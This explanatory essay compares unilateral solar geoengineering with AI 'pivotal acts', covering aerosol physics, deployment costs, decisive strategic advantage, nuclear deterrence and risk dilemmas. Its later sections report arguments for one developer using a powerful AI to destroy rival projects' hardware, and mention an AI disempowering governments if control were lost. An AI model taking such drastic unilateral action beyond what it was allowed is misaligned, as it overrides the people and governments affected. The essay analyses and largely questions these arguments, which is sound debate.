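# Unilateral Solar Geoengineering as an Analogy for Unilateral AI Deployment and Pivotal Acts

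## Background: cooling the planet alone and the idea of a pivotal act

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting a little sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. In its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), aircraft or balloons would put reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Winds would carry the particles across borders, so whoever released them at scale would change the climate of other countries too. The method also looks cheap enough that a single government might do it alone. Scholars have argued for about two decades over what would happen if one did.

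Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a similar step, which they call a pivotal act. One developer or state builds a very powerful AI and uses it to end a period of danger, usually by preventing anyone else from building a catastrophic system. Both debates concern unilateral deployment, in which one actor or a small group uses a technology with worldwide effects without the agreement of the others affected. In both, the actor defends going ahead on the grounds that waiting would be worse.

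How much one debate can inform the other depends on what each act would do in practice. The climate case is much better understood.

### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

The Earth's temperature holds steady when the sunlight it absorbs balances the infrared radiation it gives off. Greenhouse gases upset this balance by trapping infrared. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences, the carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times has changed the balance by about 2.3 watts per square metre of the planet. SAI would reduce the amount of sunlight absorbed. Clouds, air and the ground already reflect about 30 per cent of incoming sunlight, and SAI would raise that share slightly.

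In the usual design, aircraft carry sulphur dioxide gas into the lower stratosphere, which begins at about 8 kilometres near the poles and about 20 in the tropics. Over roughly a month the gas reacts with hydroxyl radicals, a reactive fragment of the water molecule, to make sulphuric acid:

SO₂ + 2OH → H₂SO₄

The acid vapour condenses into tiny droplets called sulphate aerosol. If the droplets are small enough, they scatter sunlight efficiently and send some of it back to space. Winds spread them around a hemisphere within a few months, but few cross into the other unless the release is near the equator.

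The droplets have a lifetime of one to two years in the stratosphere, whereas clouds and rain would remove them from the lower atmosphere in days or weeks. The lifetime, τ, is the time it takes for the amount to fall to about 37 per cent of its initial value. The fraction of a single injection left after t years is e^(−t/τ), so less than 5 per cent remains after three lifetimes. To keep the layer at a constant thickness, the operator has to replace what falls out. The amount in the layer then equals the yearly injection multiplied by τ, so with a lifetime of one year, the layer holds about one year's supply.

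Carbon dioxide lasts much longer. Land and oceans take up about 40 per cent of a quantity emitted today within 20 years and another 20 per cent within a century, but a fifth is still in the air after a thousand years. SAI therefore uses short-lived aerosols to offset warming from a long-lived gas. Somebody would have to keep replenishing the aerosols for decades, possibly centuries, and a sudden stop would bring the masked warming back quickly, an effect known as termination shock.

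Studies with several climate models suggest that each degree Celsius of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The change in the planet's energy balance that produces the cooling is also uncertain. When modellers simulated injecting 20 million tonnes a year in five climate models, that change ranged from 0.8 to 2 watts per square metre. Each extra tonne also produces less cooling than the one before, because the droplets grow larger as the injection rate rises, and larger droplets scatter light less efficiently and fall out sooner.

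The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 was a rough natural experiment in solar geoengineering. It put roughly 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere (some estimates go as high as 18), where the gas turned to sulphate and spread into both hemispheres. By mid-1992 the average global surface temperature had dropped by 0.3 to 0.5°C. The cooling faded over the next few years. Rainfall over land and river flow also fell, which suggests that solar geoengineering would change more than temperature.

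Pinatubo is a limited test of SAI, though. An eruption is a single pulse. Land cools fast but the ocean responds slowly, and most of the droplets had gone before the ocean could catch up. This is partly why one dose cooled the planet by less than half a degree, while a similar dose every year might cool it by a whole degree. Continuous injection would also let droplets grow larger than they do after an eruption. And researchers can learn little from a two-year episode about how decades of SAI would affect slow cycles such as El Niño. The Royal Society treats eruptions as limited analogues, useful mainly for checking climate models.

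SAI does not remove the carbon dioxide that causes warming. The gas keeps dissolving into the sea, so the oceans continue to acidify. SAI also cannot restore both the temperature and the rainfall of the earlier climate, because dimmer sunlight at the surface reduces evaporation. A world cooled by SAI therefore gets less rain on average than one that reached the same temperature by cutting greenhouse gases.

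The regional effects matter more for the question of acting alone, because they depend on choices the operator makes. If a country injected only in the northern hemisphere, that hemisphere would cool relative to the southern one, and the tropical rain belt would shift south. Northern volcanic eruptions have had this effect, and they are a leading cause of past droughts in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. In models, injecting at the equator reduces rainfall there. Modellers now prefer to inject roughly equal amounts at about 30 degrees north and south, which cools more evenly and keeps the rain belt closer to its usual position. Even then, the models disagree about which regions would get more rain and which less, and SAI might delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole.

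A state that acted alone would thus be making a choice that affects other countries' rainfall as well as the world's temperature. Most of the reassuring model results assume a coordinated programme with wide international agreement, which a lone actor would lack.

### What counts as a pivotal act

The term comes from a small circle of researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the standard definition, "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Arbital is an online reference work to which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, contributed heavily. An existential catastrophe makes a large negative difference over the same span. The billion-year scale excludes most good deeds but includes an act that settles whether humanity survives.

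A deck of cards illustrates the idea. The aces are superintelligences, AI systems far beyond human ability. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace a disaster. The other cards are lesser inventions, such as programs that play chess or trade stocks. Someone keeps dealing until an ace or another card that stops the deal comes up.

In a shuffled deck, the chance that the first ace is red equals the share of aces that are red, however many other cards there are. If a red ace stands for a good ending and one ace in ten is red, the chance of a good ending is 10 per cent, and adding or removing other cards changes only how long it takes to reach an ace. A card that raised the red share from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 to 51 would, on Arbital's account, be highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that prevented any ace from ever appearing would be momentous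 but not necessarily good, and the same caution applies to any plan to halt everyone's AI projects for ever.

Arbital treats "pivotal act" as a guarded term, one that users should not stretch, because people whose project turns out to matter less than they had hoped are tempted to defend it with a longer chain of argument. For example, an applicant for an AI safety grant might prefer to write about truck drivers losing their jobs to robots. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every link is true, economic growth has so many other causes that one more paper on trucking will hardly change the final outcome.

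The strict definition excludes every small contribution, which makes it hard to give credit for safety that builds up from many modest measures, none of them decisive. In the entry's own borderline case, even a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies is only nearly significant enough to qualify.

The meaning has also shifted. "Pivotal" once covered both good and bad decisive events, so building an AI that destroyed humanity would have been a pivotal event. Researchers kept finding that they had no precise word for the good events alone, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for those. In the newer sense, a developer who tries and causes a disaster has not performed a pivotal act. Calling a plan a pivotal act therefore assumes that it would succeed, which is in dispute when people debate whether anyone should attempt one. The term "stratospheric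 aerosol injection", by contrast, describes what the operator does and leaves the outcome open.

Two of the entry's examples show how different pivotal acts can be. In one, an AI with narrow permissions works out how to scan human brains and run them as software. Its operators use it to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so each copy has more than a year to think for every hour that passes outside. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing everybody else. In the other example, an AI built for limited tasks prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising. In what the entry calls "the nice case", it does so only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. This second kind of act is the closer parallel to geoengineering because it interferes directly with what others are doing.

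Some great achievements are not pivotal acts, including curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to settle since 1859. A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, arrived in November 2026. It is a good test of the definition because few results in mathematics could be more celebrated, yet it left the alignment problem unsolved and stopped no one from building more powerful systems.

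By this standard SAI would not qualify either. Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, put the arguable environmental existential risk from climate change at between less than 1 per cent and 3.5 per cent. Even if SAI removed all of it, the improvement would be more like the card that moves the odds from 50 to 51 than the one that moves them from 10 to 90. In both acts one party decides for all, but their advocates have very different views of what is at stake.

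### Releasing an AI, leading with it, and stopping others

People may mean quite different things when they speak of one company or country "deploying" a powerful AI, and arguments about one meaning often turn into arguments about another.

Releasing a system means letting other people use it, as companies do when they sell access to a new model. A release can affect the whole world, particularly if the system is transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the global economy or balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. But a release gives the developer no authority over anyone. It may even shrink the developer's lead, since rivals can study the product and build on what they learn.

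*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, described how a lasting lead might arise. An AI of roughly human ability could improve quickly until it far surpassed people. Since general intelligence underlies strategy, persuasion, hacking, research and production, a strong enough edge in any one of these could give the AI's controllers a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. The holder might never release the system to the public, and might also leave other people's projects alone.

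If it left the other projects alone, the danger would continue. Writers on AI use the term "acute risk period" for the time when some actor could build a catastrophic AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Using an AI to stop the dangerous projects would end that period. This requires enough capability at the right moment and a willingness to interfere with others, but not necessarily permanent supremacy. The temporary version in Arbital's example would be enough, provided somebody used the time gained to solve the underlying problem.

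These distinctions barely arise with SAI. Injecting the particles is both the deployment and the intervention, and a fleet of sulphur-carrying aircraft gives its owner little power over anything except the climate. Conclusions about unilateral geoengineering therefore apply most naturally to an AI used to stop others. They apply less well to an ordinary product release, even a very consequential one, and are little help in predicting what a government with a decisive strategic advantage would do next.

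### Who has compared the two

The pairing goes back at least to 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute brief listed geoengineering and AI together as dangers, along with synthetic biology and distributed manufacturing, and described the two in nearly the same terms: geoengineering would give single countries the power to alter the climate, and AI could give a single country a decisive strategic advantage. Beckstead and Ord (2014) repeated the pairing in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. That same year, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, treated both technologies as instances of one dilemma. The Oxford papers mainly addressed why governments and markets neglect such risks. Protection against a global catastrophe benefits everyone, so no single country captures much of the value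 of providing it.

In a case study inside the chapter by Beckstead and Ord, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge went further, using geoengineering to illustrate extreme technological risk in general. They argued that geoengineering, like AI, is a technology nobody could deploy only locally. It may be hard to stop once it is in use, and once the means exist, doing nothing is also a decision. They thought a single nation, or even a wealthy individual, could make that decision. But they also argued that not using geoengineering is feasible and perhaps the default, whereas other dangerous technologies offer short-term benefits and commercial rewards that push people to develop them.

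That contrast still holds, I would guess most readers will feel, but it is weaker than it was.

Peterson and Nicholson (2025) report in *SRM Governance Horizons* that the company Stardust Solutions has raised major funding for a proprietary sunlight-reflecting system, which it aims to make deployable by 2030.

Others have doubted that the comparison is worth making. In *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Halstead argued that scientists should put off such research for decades. Halstead thought that the major powers would have to agree before anyone could use SAI, and that they would not agree until warming approached 4°C, which is unlikely before about 2070. Halstead also thought that research in the meantime might weaken the will to cut emissions. When a reader objected that the same reasoning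 would count against early work on AI safety, Halstead replied that the cases differ in many ways, including that advanced AI might arrive within twenty years and that research on its safety has few drawbacks. These are fair points about when to start research, but they leave open whether the two cases are alike once somebody is ready to act.

Much other writing compares AI with climate change itself. Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* describes AI as "like climate change on steroids", because some experts expect catastrophic risks within years instead of decades. *Governing the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay on what climate governance can teach AI safety, makes a similar comparison. In these comparisons AI is the danger, like greenhouse gases, whereas in the geoengineering analogy it is the remedy, like the sulphate, so lessons from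 one do not automatically apply to the other.

Some work on solar geoengineering now also draws on AI. *When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026), written in March for DSG, a group that works on public deliberation about solar geoengineering, seeks lessons from three other fields. It uses gene editing as a case of technical ability advancing faster than institutions, carbon dioxide removal as a case of a new climate measure growing faster than the rules for it, and AI as a case of the search for security and the exercise of restraint. It offers such comparisons as "orientation rather than prediction", which seems the right weight to give them.

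The table matches the parts of the two cases, using the form of pivotal act that stops other people's AI projects. One clear mismatch is that greenhouse gases cause the climate danger and sulphate would mask it, whereas AI is both the danger and the tool in the second case.

| Part | Solar geoengineering | Pivotal act with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Warming from greenhouse gases | A catastrophic AI that some actor could build during the acute risk period |
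| Act | Putting sulphate in the stratosphere and renewing it | Using a powerful AI to prevent all dangerous AI projects |
| Actor | One state, a small coalition or conceivably a wealthy individual | One developer or one state |
| Those affected | People everywhere, with rainfall changing differently by region | Rival developers and states directly, and everyone through the outcome |
| What remains unsolved | Carbon dioxide in the air, ocean acidification | Alignment of later and more capable systems |

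## Whether one actor could do it alone

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, separate two tests of whether one country could cool the planet alone. The technical test is whether it has the aircraft, money and airbases, and the geopolitical test is whether it could carry on while other governments tried to stop it. They find that far fewer states would pass the geopolitical test. A developer or state that hoped to stop everyone else's dangerous AI would also face both tests.

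### What the means would cost

Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, priced a modest programme that begins in 2033 and offsets half of any further growth in the warming effect of human emissions. Aircraft release 0.2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in the first year and add another 0.2 million each year, reaching 3 million in year 15. Each million tonnes of sulphur burns to make two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The pair assumed that a million tonnes of sulphur a year cuts the energy the planet absorbs by 0.25 watts per square metre, and that each watt is worth 0.8°C. The cooling in year 15 is therefore:

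1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3°C

That works out at one degree for every 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which is within the range that climate models give.

No existing aircraft can carry such loads to 20 kilometres. Business jets, which an influential earlier study proposed modifying, cannot fly above about 16 kilometres, and fighters can reach 18 in a short climb but cannot cruise there. Smith and Wagner therefore sketched a new tanker, about as heavy as a narrow-body airliner but with twice the wing area and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board, which halves the weight it has to lift. Eight aircraft would make about 4,000 flights in the first year, and 95 would make about 60,000 in the fifteenth. The programme would cost about $3.5 billion to prepare and an average of $2.25 billion a year to run, in 2018 dollars.

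Errors in the aircraft costs would not change these figures much. Doubling the development cost adds only 7 per cent to the 15-year total of about $36 billion, and doubling the price of fuel adds 25 per cent. Changing the goal from halving the growth in the warming effect to stopping it would raise the total more, to $68.5 billion. Halving the growth would also cost $68.5 billion if sulphate cooled half as well as assumed. The estimate excludes climate monitoring, which might cost another $3 billion a year.

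A full degree of cooling is a much bigger undertaking. Wake Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) put the price at about $18 billion a year per degree, which would exclude individuals and small states. Physics World reported that injecting the aerosol higher, at 25 kilometres, would cost about $71 billion a year for the same cooling, even by the cheapest method.

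The latest estimate lowers the cost of getting started. *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought*, a 2026 article on the solar geoengineering news and information site SRM360, reports that the company Iris Aero has designed a smaller, uncrewed aircraft around an engine already on sale. Smith thinks the military would probably refuse to sell the engine intended for the 2018 design. Building two prototypes would take three years and $120 million, and getting the design ready for mass production would take a further three years and $1 billion. Lifting a million tons of material a year, enough for roughly a tenth of a degree of cooling, would take 267 aircraft at $20 million each. Flying them would cost about $930 million a year, excluding airbases, insurance and the material itself.

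Some cheaper options would have much less effect. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* estimates that modifying a business jet and releasing five tonnes of sulphur dioxide would cost about $30 million, which would attract attention but not change the climate. Modified airliners could spray over the Arctic, where the stratosphere is lower, and cool the planet by 0.1°C for billions of dollars a year. A modelling study covered in Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds* also found that low-altitude spraying could work, though the particles fall out sooner and cool less. A rich individual could therefore pay for a small, symbolic release, but cooling the planet by a degree would take the budget of a large economy.

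### The country that wants the most cooling

A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others, which economists call free riding. Cheap geoengineering creates the opposite problem. The economist Scott Barrett wrote in 2008 of its "incredible economics", and Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman later described a free-driver effect, in which the country that wants the most geoengineering sets the level for everyone if one country can afford the whole intervention.

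In a hypothetical example with three countries, A wants 2°C of cooling, B wants 1°C and C wants none. Each country's yearly loss is $100 billion multiplied by the square of the gap, in degrees, between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. Cooling comes in whole degrees, and whoever deploys it pays $18 billion a year per degree, which is Smith's estimate. The table gives the results in billions of dollars a year.

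| Cooling | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Cost of SAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 1°C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 | 218 |
| 2°C | 0 | 100 | 400 | 36 | 536 |

With no cooling, A loses $400 billion a year. It can avoid that loss by spending $36 billion, so it cools by 2°C, and B and C cannot reduce the total by doing less themselves. Together the three end up slightly worse off than with no cooling, and more than twice as badly off as at 1°C. This result depends on SAI's low price. If SAI cost more than $100 billion a degree, A would stop at 1°C, and above $300 billion it would not cool at all. The result also depends on how much the countries disagree. If B and C wanted 1.9°C and 1.8°C, A's choice would suit them almost perfectly.

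Joshua Horton, the lead author of the 2025 study, argued in 2011 that unilateral geoengineering was largely a myth, because states able to deploy would have strong reasons to cooperate. The numbers above help illustrate these reasons. If A moves from 1°C to 2°C, it gains $82 billion a year after paying for the flights, but C loses $300 billion and B loses $100 billion. C could pay A $100 billion a year to stop at 1°C, and both would gain. B and C could also threaten trade penalties worth more than $82 billion. The simple free-driver argument includes the cost of sulphur and aircraft but omits the cost of other governments' opposition.

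Geography gives other countries some leverage too. The plan that Smith and Wagner priced uses bases near 15 and 30 degrees of latitude in both hemispheres, and no country comes close to spanning that range. In the Americas, the two bases near 30 degrees would be roughly at Houston and the northern tip of Uruguay. An operator without overseas bases would need host countries, which could ask for a say in how much cooling there is.

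But such a bargain works only if the objectors have something to offer A or threaten it with. If C is poor and far away, A may ignore it.

### Deploying against objections

Horton and colleagues tried to identify which states could deploy solar geoengineering without willing partners. They considered a large, fast programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by 2050 and maintain that cooling, using flights from the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. They think it would be unwise because the planet would cool by about 0.5°C a decade, more than twice the current rate of warming. They chose to study it because some influential commentators are contemplating something similar.

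For the technical test, the study listed the companies able to build suitable airframes and engines and matched them with their home countries. It treats the companies' abilities as belonging to the state because they rely so heavily on government contracts and finance. This also excludes a billionaire acting alone, whose aircraft supplier would answer to a government. The ten remaining states are the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The need for bases hardly shortens the list, because six of the ten already have suitable access, India may be close enough to the equator, and the other three are rich enough that they might obtain it.

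The new Iris Aero design does not obviously add to the list of actors that could do it alone. Horton told SRM360 that the design might cut the time needed to build a fleet from ten years to five, but that the engine's maker is still part of the American and British defence industries.

The geopolitical test relies on a theory of international relations in which two superpowers limit what other states can do. In 2023 the United States spent about $916 billion on its armed forces and China $269 billion, while Russia, in third place, spent $109 billion. Horton and colleagues imagine India starting a large programme against the wishes of both superpowers. China could cut off the ingredients that India's drug industry imports, or press Russia to withhold spare parts from India's armed forces, and either superpower could attack India's digital networks. Horton and colleagues conclude that only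 the United States and China could deploy against strong opposition, and that only they could stop the other eight. They consider it impossible to know in advance whether one superpower could stop the other.

As a check, the study looks at three Cold War disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted scientific research in Antarctica, and it went ahead. Both came to oppose atmospheric nuclear tests, and the tests eventually ended. They disagreed about Project West Ford, an American plan to put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit for military communications. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt, but the United States launched it anyway in 1963.

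One case for each pattern is weak evidence, and nuclear testing is a less reassuring case than the study suggests. The superpowers agreed to their ban in 1963, but France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China, not yet a superpower, until 1980. A middle power that kept up SAI for 11 or 17 years against similar disapproval would have changed the climate long before it gave in.

The findings also apply only to a big programme. Any of the ten states could start a smaller one, and the superpowers might not care enough to stop it. David Keith, who co-wrote the study, told a 2026 panel that a modest deployment "really could start in just a couple of years", SRM360 reported.

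All this assumes that the deployer wants a cooler planet. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, think researchers should start from rivalry. Scenarios designed to find the best use of SAI usually assume that countries will cooperate for at least a century. Möller and Young expect that some states may be interested in SAI for security or power. They note that members of the US Congress have often asked in hearings whether rival powers were working on the technology, rather than whether it would help with climate change. They also argue that a state could use SAI for coercion by threatening to start or withhold it, even though nobody can aim the particles at a single country. A great power might not need to find host countries, because the United States has access to airstrips around the world and China's overseas investments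 in transport may soon give it similar reach.

If the essay is right, the technical test is easier to pass than the cost studies imply, because a state that wants leverage or disruption doesn't need to cool the planet evenly. It could inject aerosols in one hemisphere without bases in the other. But the essay is a call for research and offers no evidence that any government has such a plan. In early modelling of lone action, Diao, Keys and colleagues (2025) designed a scenario with a geopolitically plausible initiator, simulated the resulting climate and then explored two ways others might react.

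### Whether AI could overcome the objectors

Unlike a fleet of sulphur-carrying aircraft, a sufficiently powerful AI might protect its owner from sanctions or attack, so with AI, passing the first test might be enough to pass the second.

The idea that one actor could act alone underlies the concept of a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition from a then-unpublished manuscript by Coates, which requires the holder to prevail across all levers of power and to do so permanently. A state that could win every cyber-battle but no land war would not qualify, nor would one that dominated everything for two years and then lost its lead.

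In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that a state with a strategic monopoly through AI could rearrange world affairs to suit itself, and they compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes both passages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further and expects the advantage from superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

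Much depends on whether that last claim is true, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the claim is probably false. Nuclear weapons allow a weak state to destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. An AI that made its owner vastly richer would not change this. To escape retaliation, the owner would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived.

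A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

To be 99 per cent sure of getting every warhead, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995 per cent against each. At 95 per cent, ten warheads would survive on average. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, discussed the problem on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarised that even a 95 per cent effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real target, so its leaders would have to trust an untested plan.

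In practice, some warheads would survive or fail together, and this may be where AI could help an attacker most. A cyber-attack on the networks that carry launch orders might block the launch of many weapons at once. Rodriguez lists this as perhaps the most plausible way to cripple a nuclear response. Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or bring down the government before its rival recovered. States can also disconnect more of their systems from outside networks. An article in Lawfare argues that American warheads are not networked and hackers cannot reach them directly, although it accepts that the systems for sending orders might be vulnerable.

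A perfect defence looks no easier to achieve. Fearon expects that a shield against missiles would drive rivals to other methods, such as smuggling small bombs into the country or hiding weapons on the seabed. Cheap decoys would make the defender's task much harder.

Patell and Guest agree that escaping retaliation would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and report that Coates considers a decisive advantage unlikely for this reason. In contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

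The disagreement is partly about time. A worried state would have to build most of Fearon's countermeasures, and it might not finish them if it fell far behind within months. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open a dangerous window. But they point out that the leader's armed forces would also need time to test new weapons and learn to use them (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*). Fearon's argument therefore seems strong against a moderate lead and less certain against an enormous one. It also applies only to states with nuclear weapons, and other countries would have much less to fall back on.

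A pivotal act would stop other people's AI projects, which is far less than conquering their countries, and a rival might hesitate to start a nuclear war over a wrecked data centre. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk and the side that cares more may win. But a government that thought its survival depended on its AI programme would accept a lot of risk. The actor would also have to reach every dangerous project, including any it did not know about, whereas an SAI operator only has to keep its own aircraft flying.

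### How narrow the lead is

No developer has shown a lead as large as these arguments require. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models were roughly tied. The comparison does not cover models that either company is keeping in-house, and because both companies are American, it does not measure the gap between the United States and China. Still, a rough tie is far from the position that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

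A bigger lead might not last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that American projects probably lack the security to keep China from tracking their technical progress. However, Patell and Guest raise the possibility that a small lead could compound into a large one. If so, a tie in one month would be poor evidence about the next year.

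A company would be in a weaker position than a state. AI developers depend less on government contracts than aircraft makers do, but their data centres are on some government's territory, and that government could take them over or shut them down. Patell and Guest think the US government might buy strategic capabilities from AI companies or become more closely involved with them, and they add that foreign governments may assume close ties even where few exist. A developer that wanted to act alone might therefore need its own government's consent, and rival governments would probably blame that government for whatever followed. The developer would also have to keep control of its system. IAPS warns that if the developer lost control, the AI could disempower both the United States and China.

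"Cheap and available to one" is currently a poor description of a pivotal act. Engineers already know how to build the aircraft that SAI needs and can estimate their price, but nobody knows what it would cost to build an AI able to stop all the others, or whether money would be enough. Even SAI is cheap and available only to a large state, and perhaps to only two such states if others were determined to oppose it. The free-driver argument would apply more closely to AI if one developer got far ahead, since the most willing actor could then impose its choice on everyone else. But SAI would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, so the strongest states could still restrain the rest, while an AI able to stop all the others might give a company or a middling state power it had never had.

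## The argument for acting alone to end a danger

An actor able to cool the planet or stop everyone's dangerous AI projects would still need a reason to do so without asking others. People give much the same argument in both debates. They say that a catastrophe is coming, that the world is failing to deal with it together, and that one actor could avert it and therefore should. Each step is open to doubt, including the step from "could" to "should".

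### Baum's dilemma

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, described the choice civilisation faces when a risky step would greatly improve the human condition if it worked but could end civilisation if it failed. He introduced it with the example of Russian roulette, which few people would play for a million dollars, though someone who was broke and chronically ill might consider it. The American physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 faced such a choice, because some of them worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance was tiny and went ahead, although they recommended more work in their report on the question.

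Civilisation can either live with the warming or rely on SAI, which a war or pandemic might interrupt. Baum thinks civilisation could plausibly survive the worst of ordinary warming but collapse if the masked warming came back all at once. In that case, it should do without SAI, however painful the warming became.

The other case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many domains as people do. Baum asks whether humanity should launch an AGI that has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, if humanity would otherwise have a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else. If survival is all that matters and these are the only options, launching is better, because it raises the chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent.

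But that treats waiting as a decision never to launch. Suppose instead that humanity can wait twenty years and then choose. The wait carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and research during it cuts the risk of launching from 50 to 30 per cent. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is:

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

Waiting is now clearly better than launching at once, and remains so as long as the research brings the launch risk below about 44 per cent. If the research achieves nothing, waiting gives only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and humanity should have launched straight away.

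Waiting can also reveal how bad the danger is. The 60 per cent might be an average of two possibilities that look alike today, one with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and the other with 30 per cent. If humanity could find out which was true, it would launch only in the first case, and its overall risk would fall to 40 per cent. Waiting would be worthwhile if the wait itself carried less than about a 17 per cent chance of extinction.

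These calculations assume that the option to act will still be there later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release catastrophically dangerous models. They might not notice when they had passed the point of no return. Barnett recommends fairly cheap steps that would let governments restrain AI later if they chose to, but does not conclude that anyone should gamble now. The timing of SAI raises a similar problem. According to *Climate engineering reconsidered*, waiting too long might leave countries unable to reverse some changes, while acting before any warning signs would create new dangers for an uncertain benefit.

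In 2014 Baum thought neither decision had to be made yet, and suggested making both risks less tempting. Cutting emissions would reduce both the warming and the rebound in temperature if SAI stopped. Improving people's lives would make a risky AGI launch less attractive. In Baum's dilemma, human civilisation makes the choice. Getting from "humanity should take this risk" to "this company should take it for humanity" requires further premises, and the argument for a pivotal act is an attempt to supply them.

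### The case for a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes the idea, set out the argument in 2022 after hearing it from dozens of people. In outline:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
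3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware that the other projects depend on.

Critch accepts both premises but amends the second to say that the world, not just the group that got there first, lets the other projects carry on.

Yudkowsky (2022) defends the premises in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading project is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. If all the strongest developers held back, they would only delay this. Building a weak and harmless AI would not help either, since a rival could still build a dangerous one six months later. He concludes that the first project to reach this capability has to align an AI powerful enough to take one very large action that stops the others.

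Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, with swarms of microscopic machines. The example is meant to show roughly how much power the task needs. Yudkowsky does not advocate it, and thinks other acts would be easier to align, though just as politically unacceptable. *AGI Ruin* denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", which an AI could perform while being too weak to be dangerous. People cannot stop the other projects today because those projects' developers are about as capable as they are. They would need an AI that can do things they could not have worked out themselves, and such an AI is too capable to be safe simply by being weak.

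Yudkowsky sees the situation as so desperate that he would accept an AGI that carried out the task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting those odds makes sense if the alternative is almost certain extinction, but is monstrous if the alternative is a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The argument therefore depends at least as much on the estimate of the danger as on any claim about what the act would achieve.

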